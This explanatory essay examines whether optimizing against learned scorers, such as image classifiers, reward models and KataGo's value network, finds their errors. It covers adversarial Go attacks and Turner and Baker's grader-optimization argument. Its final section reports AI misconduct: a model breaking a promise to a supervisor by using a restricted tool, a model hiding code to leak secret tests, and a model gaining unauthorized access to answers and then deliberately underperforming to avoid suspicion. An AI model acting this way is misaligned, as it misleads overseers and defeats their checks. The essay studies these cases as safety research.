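The layers probably help because the gradient for the coarsest value sums the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. Fine, noisy changes mostly cancel out in that sum, but a broad change that improves the match adds up across the picture. The search therefore makes large-scale changes quickly instead of filling the picture with static. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge they have no complete theory of why this works so well.

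Without the layers, random shifts, noise and two more CLIP models gave the pictures some structure but didn't make them coherent. Adding the layers gave them the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs. The method contains no information about volcanoes, so their shape must have come from CLIP. That makes the pictures better evidence about a learned concept than the generator experiments.

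Quality varied between runs and captions, and some versions of CLIP worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker judged the pictures themselves and didn't ask other people to rate them.

They also had to penalize any resemblance to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the search from producing images that contained the caption's words. A picture with "volcano" written on it can be realistic without showing a volcano, so restricting a search to natural-looking inputs removes static but not this kind of error.

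### Realistic plans and unfamiliar ones

The same learned concept can therefore yield noise or a plausible picture, depending on how the search is restricted. This makes premise 2 conditional, since a search finds the places where a learned concept diverges from the human one only if it can reach them and its path leads there. Soares's remark fairly describes unrestricted searches against ordinary classifiers, but not every search for a high score.

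Grace's critic in the comments agreed that a generative prior keeps pictures realistic, but objected that it does so by trading quality for typicality. That trade does little harm for faces, which are common in photographs. But the best futures may be unlike anything in the training data, and plans that must resemble earlier ones may achieve little that is new. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce few or no good faces when guided by a classifier.

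Nobody in the discussion tested this, but the 2016 generator provides limited evidence. It was trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, yet it produced good images for a network that classifies 205 kinds of places and less clear ones for a network that recognizes human actions in video. A prior can evidently extend somewhat beyond its training data, though ImageNet photographs also contain plenty of scenery and people.

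Grace's defender answered that an AI could make plans the way diffusion models make pictures. One network would generate realistic plans, another would estimate how good they are, and the AI would sample plans that are probably good instead of searching for the one with the highest score. Retraining the first network on the results of its own plans would gradually make new kinds of plan familiar. The defender conceded that when existing planners of this type give more weight to the score, their plans score higher but become less realistic.

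This protects an AI less well when people give it a more ambitious goal. Suppose the scorer accepts every plan that would achieve the goal, but wrongly accepts one in 100,000 of the others. If one generated plan in 1,000 would achieve the goal, about 99% of the accepted plans are good. If only one in a million would achieve it, the same scorer accepts about ten bad plans for every good one. The bad plans would all look realistic, because the generator produced them.

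A more reliable scorer would help in both cases. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) combines the two remedies for images by guiding a diffusion model with an adversarially trained classifier. Adversarial training needs correct judgements, and for plans these are hardest to get when the plan is ambitious, which is also when the scorer's errors matter most.

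## Search against learned models of human preference and of winning at Go

A planner that samples realistic plans still needs a scorer to choose among them. Such scorers are already in use. AI companies train language models against networks that predict which answers people prefer, and Go programs choose moves with the help of a network that estimates who is winning. Because these networks score how good something is rather than identify what a picture shows, they offer the closest tests of premise 3, the analogy between image concepts and a concept of value.

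### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is one kind of grader, an evaluator whose score another process optimizes. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number. Training fits these numbers to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

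P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. If people chose B, the loss is −log(0.27), or 1.31, and training lowers A's score relative to B's.

Developers can optimize against the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers, and training repeatedly changes its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

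### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such optimization affects the quality of the answers. Human ratings of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs and then optimized against them. The gold score stands in for the human concept V, and the proxy score is the learned concept V̂.

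They measured search pressure by how far optimization moved the language model from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, and averages this over the answers that the optimized model gives. If a model now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 100 tries, the KL divergence is log(100), or 4.6. For best-of-n selection it is

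KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. Two curves fitted the average gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. This best-of-n example uses illustrative values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, because Gao and colleagues plot the constants without listing them. The score is in standard deviations, and the average answer before optimization scores 0.

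| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these values, the gold score peaks at 147 answers, and searching through 24 million does no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning had to move the model much further than best-of-n did, as measured by KL divergence, both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

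The optimizer's curse alone would make the winning answers overrated but not worse, so the fall shows that the proxies' errors are uneven across answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

The winning answers are readable. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest score from a small proxy, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer described a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole at 0.55, above the sponge, so it is also an imperfect measure of riddle answers.

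The experiment also leaves out the errors people make. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold score would not reveal this kind of failure if the gold model had learned from the same mistaken judgements.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues tested proxies with 3 million to 3 billion weights. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization and led to higher gold scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than guessing.

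A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion, though the larger model gained less from optimization because it started with better answers. Gao and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, since neither of these two could manipulate the proxy deliberately.

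Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain from optimization is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two terms, more search can help. When the logarithm is smaller, the data set the limit. If p is 1%, for instance, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3σ and 300,000 allow 4.2σ, so 500 times as much data doesn't even double the limit.

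Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score reached, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But they used the gold score to find the best stopping point for each proxy, which a developer who has only the proxy score can't do.

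Accuracy on a test set doesn't reveal it either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that read two stories and state in words which is better. The gold model was a language model with 32 billion weights, trained on votes for stories on Reddit. On stories written by people, the smaller reward models that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than those that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained against the reward models that answered at once wrote stories that the gold model rated higher.

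In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and a gap of that size normally means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons. A judge without special training led to a rating of 542 at the same point, although it was only about 60% accurate on the test stories, compared with more than 80% for the trained judge. In a separate test, a judge saved partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better writer than its more accurate final version did.

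Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the writer. Stories could lose variety and still get a high gold rating. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version began with the same line. Judges that answer immediately may owe part of their advantage to the gold model, which also answers immediately. When Raychev and colleagues showed pairs of stories to a different learned judge, it chose the story from training with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

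*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found a similar gap between testing and use. Among several small reward models with slightly different test losses, the one with the worst loss withstood optimization, while some with better losses did not. Combining several reward models reduced overoptimization. Gao and colleagues propose collecting fresh comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model each time. If their formula for reinforcement learning holds within every round, covering the same total distance d in k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, though they did not test this.

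Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too when GPT-4 judges the answers. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, agreement with the user and fabricated reasoning, all of which a hurried reader might like, among the typical results of too much optimization.

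### Pictures tuned to please

Developers also tune image generators on learned preference scores. One widely used scorer, HPS, is a version of CLIP that researchers trained further on people's choices between pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues used it to tune a small image generator, Janus-Pro (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). As the HPS score rose, the pictures gained vivid backgrounds and striking colours. They then became over-saturated and unrealistic, and matched their prompts less well. Shortly after 1,200 training steps, the measurements collapsed.

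The pictures also contained duplicated limbs, misshapen tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues checked whether HPS penalizes such faults, using 202 pairs in which people had marked one picture as free of them. HPS scored the faultless picture higher in 108 pairs, hardly more than the 101 expected from guessing. Another scorer, trained to predict how attractive people find a picture, did so in only 84. Searching for high scores would therefore do little to prevent these faults.

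Other image generators go wrong in other ways. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that image quality collapsed after about 160 steps of tuning on a version of HPS, while the score kept rising. With a different scorer, the pictures turned unnaturally dark. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the generator began adding people nobody had asked for and drifted towards an anime style. A preference score not used in the tuning rose at first, then stalled or fell, much like Gao and colleagues' gold score.

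*Pref-GRPO* offers one explanation for the collapse. The training method generates several pictures for a prompt, subtracts the average score from each picture's score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Scores of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 then have practically the same effect as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Once all the pictures score about the same, training amplifies differences that may only be errors in the scorer. *Pref-GRPO* proposes comparing the pictures in pairs instead and rewarding each for the share of comparisons it wins.

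Much of the evidence for this decline comes from other learned scores and from researchers looking at the pictures. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which people compared pictures separately for visual quality and for how well they matched the prompt, though the raters were the paper's own authors. Visual quality and prompt match need separate ratings because a picture can please people while ignoring the request. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an attractive picture that scores highly on a newer version of HPS but doesn't meet the prompt's specific requirements.

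Tuning on HPS also improved realism on a benchmark called WISE, where the score of Hong and colleagues' generator rose from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding a second scorer, built from only about 200 examples to detect visible faults, raised this to 0.58. That scorer picked the faultless picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a preference model on about 5 million human votes, yet still adds separate scores for following the prompt and a penalty for known ways of exploiting the reward.

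### Beating a superhuman Go program

The rules of Go determine who has won, so there is no need for a stand-in for human judgement. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. The program combines these estimates with a search that looks ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

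In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but could not access its weights or compute gradients. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending games early, while the attacker was ahead on points. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

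Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from ending games early and trained a new attacker. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% at 10 million visits, a search that can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

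KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. However, the attacker loses to amateurs, and its method did not work well against an early version of KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against a second superhuman program and 3.5% against a third, without training against either. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, and a player that weak should never beat either program.

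### Why correct rules did not prevent the mistake

KataGo's software applies the rules of capture and scoring exactly, so every game it learned from was labeled with the correct winner. But no program can play out every continuation of every position, so KataGo also needs a learned estimate of who will win. It learns this estimate from games against itself, so training only requires the estimate to be accurate on positions that arise in those games.

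In a comment on the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested how the estimate goes wrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. This would count each liberty once in a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the totals can keep going round and count the same liberties again. A ring with 6 liberties might appear to have 18 after three circuits, so the network would rate it as safe when it was close to capture.

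Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. To count liberties correctly, the network would have to track which ones it had already counted, which would use more of its capacity and almost never improve a prediction. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right. The misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded, which supports the explanation.

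Readers disagreed about what this implies for learned concepts. One saw evidence against learning systems naturally arriving at the same concepts as people, since KataGo had learned even a concept as simple as a liberty slightly wrong. Another thought that KataGo had nearly learned the right concept and that training for robustness would bring it closer. Both descriptions fit premise 1, because the learned concept matches the true one in almost all natural games but diverges on positions that an opponent can deliberately create.

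### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who, after the attack became known, started a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing as the defence, and it won 92% of games with a slightly different ring.

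The defended program also had an unrelated weakness. A new attacker got it to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. The network misjudged the position even though its input includes the moves that this rule forbids.

The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. With enough search, each new version of KataGo won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. More search protected far better against another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

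For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The transformer lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits, again because of rings, so convolution can't be the whole cause. This result is consistent with Wu's point about rare positions, because the transformer also learned by playing itself and could have learned a similar shortcut for counting.

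These defences partly worked. Defending against any one known attack takes few resources, and the later attacks took more effort. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers used 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so a faster way to find varied attacks might allow a much stronger defence. For now, strong Go programs seem to be, as Wu put it in Scientific American, "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

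### How these failures compare with fooling images

The Go results weaken one objection to premise 3, which is that adversarial images exploit how networks process sensory input rather than their concepts. A Go board has no faint textures to exploit, since every point is empty, black or white. The attacker makes only legal moves, and amateurs can see that the ring is in danger. The program's error is in evaluating the position, which is closer to a mistake about value than misreading a photograph is.

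Averaging partly explains why the decline looks gradual in Gao and colleagues' curves and sudden in Go. On the sponge riddle, the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.15 when the number of answers rose from 10 to 30. Only the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. Such a curve lets developers who regularly ask people to rate new answers stop optimizing when the ratings begin to fall, but KataGo's confidence gave no comparable warning.

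Fooling images often look like static, while high-scoring answers are fluent and high-scoring pictures are colourful. The difference probably comes from which candidates each search considers. Best-of-n selection considers only answers that a language model would write, so the language model acts as a generative prior. Thompson and colleagues ran a less restricted search for text that activates a neuron, and found odd phrases and misspellings. The reward-model experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a search over all possible text would find. But a fluent wrong answer may be more dangerous than static, because people are less likely to notice that anything is wrong.

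The amount of search also varied widely. One gradient step can fool an image classifier, and 160 training steps were enough to ruin an image generator's pictures. The ring attack took more than 2,000 GPU-days of computing, partly because the attacker had no gradients and had to learn from whole games. A flaw that takes this much computing to find can still be easy to exploit, since Pelrine needed only a board and some practice.

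The true score can fall without the result being catastrophic. The tornado answer is useless but harmless, and the WISE results suggest that an over-optimized model may still be better than the original. The pessimistic argument requires the top-scoring option to be terrible, but most of the top-scoring options in the preference experiments were mediocre. The Go results come closer to what the argument requires, because KataGo lost from positions it had rated as almost certain wins, though a separate program had to be trained to lead it into them.

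## Whether an AI would search for inputs that fool its own values

KataGo lost because a second program steered games towards KataGo's errors. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument about values is that an AI guided by a learned concept of value would, without any such opponent, search for whatever scores highest on that concept and so encounter the concept's errors. Turner and Baker argued in 2022 that some AI designs would do this and others would not.

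### An AI that aims at a score

Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train a second part, the actor, to find plans that the grader rates highly. Suppose the training works perfectly, so the actor's only goal is a high rating. If the grader predicts 1,000 diamonds for the best genuine plan and a million for a plan that exploits a flaw in the grader, the actor will choose the second plan, as its designers trained it to do.

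The actor can fool the grader without tampering with any equipment. The grader could be a formula inside the AI, or a standard such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. The argument is about what the finished AI aims at, not how people scored it during training. An AI rewarded for touching diamonds might end up caring about diamonds, rewards or something else.

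Turner and Baker think that better graders would not solve the problem. They imagine a panel of enhanced people who think about each plan for 5,000 years before rating it. Some possible plan would probably impair the panel and make it give an enormous rating. Designers could try to improve the grader as fast as the actor, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker doubt that judging is still easier when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs plans to get past it. The Go experiments give them some support, because nine rounds of defensive training did not make KataGo safe from new attacks.

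The difficulty arises even when the goal is simple. A grader for petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe would be just as vulnerable to an actor that could do anything in the world to raise the grader's rating. Turner and Baker take this as a sign that the problem comes from the design, not from the complexity of human values.

Turner later gave a personal estimate of about 95% that nobody will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. A grader with no errors would be safe to maximize. So would one that accepts only a single plan written out in advance, as Turner concedes, but its designers would already have done the planning.

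### The two children

Turner and Baker explain the alternative with a story about a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. In one version, the child comes to care about how his mother would evaluate his work and behaviour. In the other, he cares about working hard and behaving well. At first, the child does the same things in both versions.

The first child gradually learns how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she unknowingly rates plans a little higher if they involve time near the gym. He therefore works a little less and spends more time there. Once he is vastly more intelligent, he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head would make his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child could discover the same fact but would have no use for it, because scribbling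 is not hard work.

Some readers doubted that an intelligent agent could work like the second child, so Turner described the child's first day at school in detail. His friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in math class and learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away. He compares two options by how much he expects to learn, but he doesn't search for the plan he would rate highest. Most people plan like this. They think of a few things to do on a free afternoon and pick the one that sounds best, without trying to discover what could possibly sound best to them.

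The same contrast applies to an AI with a learned concept of a diamond. If it searches all possible plans for the one whose predicted result most strongly activates that concept, the chosen plan may produce an object that barely resembles a diamond, just as an image classifier can label orange and blue stripes a starfish. If it instead reads about how diamonds form, compares a few manufacturing methods and builds a press, it will probably make diamonds, even though its concept has the same flaws.

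Turner and Baker conclude that the danger comes from maximizing an evaluation over all plans rather than from imperfect values. Turner compares two people obsessed with diamonds, one who prefers pink ones and one who prefers white. Their values differ, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. If Turner and Baker are right, a learned concept of value could have every weakness found in image classifiers and still guide an AI safely.

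### Mistakes the AI could recognize

How reassuring this argument is depends on the kind of error. In an example from an online debate about it, an AI wants a million dollars. It could alter its own sensors so that it seems to see the money, but it predicts that it would then have no money, so it rejects the plan. It could also print a million dollars in counterfeit notes. If its learned concept of money doesn't distinguish counterfeit notes from real ones, it will predict that it would have a million dollars and go ahead.

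Turner and Baker claim that an agent has no reason to seek plans that merely look good to it. This is convincing for the altered sensors but much less so for the counterfeit notes, which are good by the AI's own standards. Fooling images are more like the counterfeit notes. CLIP scored an unrecognizable image as a better match for the title of the "Mona Lisa" than the painting itself, and an AI with no other concept of the painting could not discover the mistake by looking more carefully.

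The debate centered on "Liemonds", an imaginary material that fits an AI's concept of diamonds and is far cheaper to make. A defender of Turner and Baker said that such an AI would have no particular reason to think of Liemonds. It would study geology, visit jewelers and read about diamond presses, all of which lead to diamonds. Its successes would then strengthen the habits that produced them.

The critic replied that any capable planner looks for easier ways to get what it wants, and that Liemonds are one. Similarly, a person who cares about saving lives might think of freezing people's heads so that engineers could one day upload their minds to a computer. Uploaded minds played no part in how that person came to value life. They reached the idea by ordinary reasoning about how to save more lives, not by looking for a loophole in the concept of a life.

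The example shows that a planner can reach strange cases without trying to, although uploading may not be an error, since people disagree about whether it would save anyone. The experiment with concentric spheres supports the defender, because random sampling missed the network's rare errors and only a search that followed the gradient found them. An AI that thinks of plans because they are known ways of making diamonds is not following the gradient of its own score. But the defender's case weakens as the goal becomes more ambitious. An AI that wants as many diamonds as possible has a strong reason to examine every easy substitute, and it would not object to Liemonds when it found them.

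### Selection without any wish to be fooled

A second reply is that what the AI wants makes no difference. Many planning systems have one network that proposes actions, another that predicts their results and a third that scores those results. The system takes the action with the best predicted score. This favors overrated plans, an effect called the optimizer's curse, even though no part of the system is trying to fool the scorer.

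Selection can find a scorer's errors by accident. In a deliberate search, the planner looks for candidates that exploit the scorer, for instance by following the slope of the score or studying how the scorer works. In accidental selection, the candidates come from elsewhere and the planner only keeps the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-n selection is purely accidental, since the language model writes its answers without any information about the reward model. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that the quality of the winning answers eventually fell as the number of answers grew.

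However, the number of candidates needed is very different. Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans that occur to an AI is terrible but outscores every good plan, and each plan is drawn independently. The table gives the chance that the AI chooses a terrible plan.

| Plans considered per decision | In one decision | At least once in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
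| 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

An AI that can follow the gradient of its score might find a terrible plan in its first decision, just as a single gradient step is often enough to fool an image classifier. So Turner and Baker are right that avoiding deliberate search helps a lot. The last column supports a third reply, that considering few plans reduces the risk without removing it. An AI that considers 100 plans at a time is fairly safe in any one decision, but not over many decisions.

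Turner and Baker accept that a milder form of the curse would remain. A person choosing among three research projects might be in a bad mood while considering the best one and so pass it over. That would be a loss, but not a deadly one. Whether an AI's accidental errors would be equally mild depends on how bad its overrated plans are, which the planner's design doesn't determine.

KataGo is some evidence that an AI's search would rarely find inputs that fool its own values. It compares thousands of positions per move using a flawed network, yet it plays far better than any person, so its search rarely leads it into the network's worst errors. But KataGo trained on games against itself, and whenever its search chose an overrated move, the result of the game helped correct the network. An AI that makes long-term plans in the real world would get far fewer such corrections.

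### Choosing less strictly

An AI could also be less strict about taking the top score. One participant in the debate described a planner that picks a future *h* at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(U(h)/T).

U is the score the AI gives to a possible future, and the temperature T sets how much that score affects its choice. The planner nearly always picks the highest-scoring option when T is very low, and picks almost at random when T is very high.

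Suppose there is one terrible plan with a score of 20, a thousand good plans with a score of 10, and a million useless plans with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the planner picks the terrible plan about 95% of the time. At a temperature of 5, it almost never does, but it picks a useless plan 99% of the time. With these numbers, no temperature makes it pick a good plan more than a third of the time.

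This supports the critic's complaint that weakening an AI's search can make it safe, but also makes it less useful. The planner would do much better with fewer useless plans to choose from. With a thousand instead of a million, a temperature of 5 would give a good plan about 87% of the time and the terrible one less than 1% of the time. A learned sense of which plans are worth considering would therefore improve the results a great deal, as generative priors did for images.

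Turner and Baker see similar difficulties with simpler fixes. If the highest possible rating is 1, many bad plans may receive it along with some good ones, and an AI that picks any plan above a threshold could pick a bad one. Sampling from the best few percent of an ordinary range of plans requires someone to define that range and decide how large a share is safe.

### Competition, and conflict within one AI

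Even if cautious planners are possible, agents that search harder might outcompete them. Turner replies that searching over all plans is wasteful. The search would keep turning up misleading plans, and the agent would have to spend effort protecting its judgement from them, so a sensible agent would spend that effort elsewhere.

Whether an agent benefits from searching harder depends on how its errors are distributed. In the earlier example, where true values and errors vary equally, the best-looking of 10 options has an average true value of about 1.1, and the best-looking of 1,000 has about 2.3, so an agent that stopped at 10 would do worse than one that kept searching. When errors are uneven, as with the reward models, the true value eventually starts to fall as the search continues, and an agent that searches past that point does worse than a more cautious one.

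But competition discourages excessive search only if someone measures how well the plans actually work. If customers choose between two AI systems by how good their plans look, and plans that fool the AI's scorer also fool the customers, they will choose the system that searches harder even when its plans are worse. Developers do the same on a smaller scale when they pick the model with the best reward-model score.

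Part of an agent could also deliberately search for inputs that fool the agent's values, even if the agent as a whole doesn't want this. In Turner's example, a person's desire for luxury makes them consider buying a golden laptop and dwell on how much the purchase would help the economy, so that their altruism doesn't lead them to reject it. People call this motivated reasoning. Turner expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent would settle such conflicts by a kind of internal bargain, but offers no evidence for this.

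Training might even teach a planner to exploit its own scorer. The critic in the debate imagined a planner that finds a new flaw in its scorer about every 100 training steps. Exploiting the flaw earns a high score until people's ratings correct the scorer about 50 steps later. The correction fixes that flaw, but the planner's habit of trying odd tricks has only ever been rewarded. The defender answered that habits that lead to real diamonds are rewarded all the time, and so would crowd out a habit that is rewarded only occasionally. Neither tested this on a real system.

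### Which child training produces

Turner and Baker's advice is for designers. Developers train language models with graders that score the models' work, so they might still produce something like the first child unintentionally. Turner holds that such training strengthens whatever ways of thinking led to high scores and need not make a model care about the scores themselves.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tested how far models aim to do what their grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

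They had a language model write thousands of fictional news articles, memos and similar documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader favors list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users favor ordinary loops. In another set, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then asked both copies to write code. Their measure is

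gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader favors them) − (rate when the grader favors loops).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sides with users would have a negative gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that the team didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them, or recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

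The documents had to set two authorities against each other because models tend to assume that authorities agree. In an early trial, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must want them too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. They also measured a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

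They then applied the method to saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users and leadership, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. One further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

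| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the late model resembles the child who cares about the evaluation much more closely than the early model does. Both sets of documents also made the early model break fewer promises, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty, which complicates the comparison. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

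Breaking the promise gave the grader what it rewarded, according to the documents. That is an attempt to satisfy the grader, but not yet a search for its mistakes. Højmark and colleagues collect other cases that come closer to such a search. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. An Anthropic system card describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. Both models deliberately worked against an outside grader, but none of these cases tests whether a model searches for plans that its own concept of a good outcome misjudges.

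The trend may not hold for every model. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the same experiment on Olmo 3 and not finding the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It may have had less reinforcement learning than o3, or a different kind.

Such differences may be due to how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. The proposal rests on a toy mathematical model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail, however rare it was at the start.

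Training on more types of task can favour working out what the grader rewards over learning tricks that work on only one type. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks. If they are all of one type, a trick specific to that type can earn rewards 10,000 times. If they are evenly split among 100 types, each such trick can earn rewards only 100 times, while working out what the grader rewards can still earn them 10,000 times. Such arguments are hard to check without measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Like the experiments on o3, the framework concerns how training shapes a model's behaviour, and does not measure whether a model searches for inputs that fool its own concepts.

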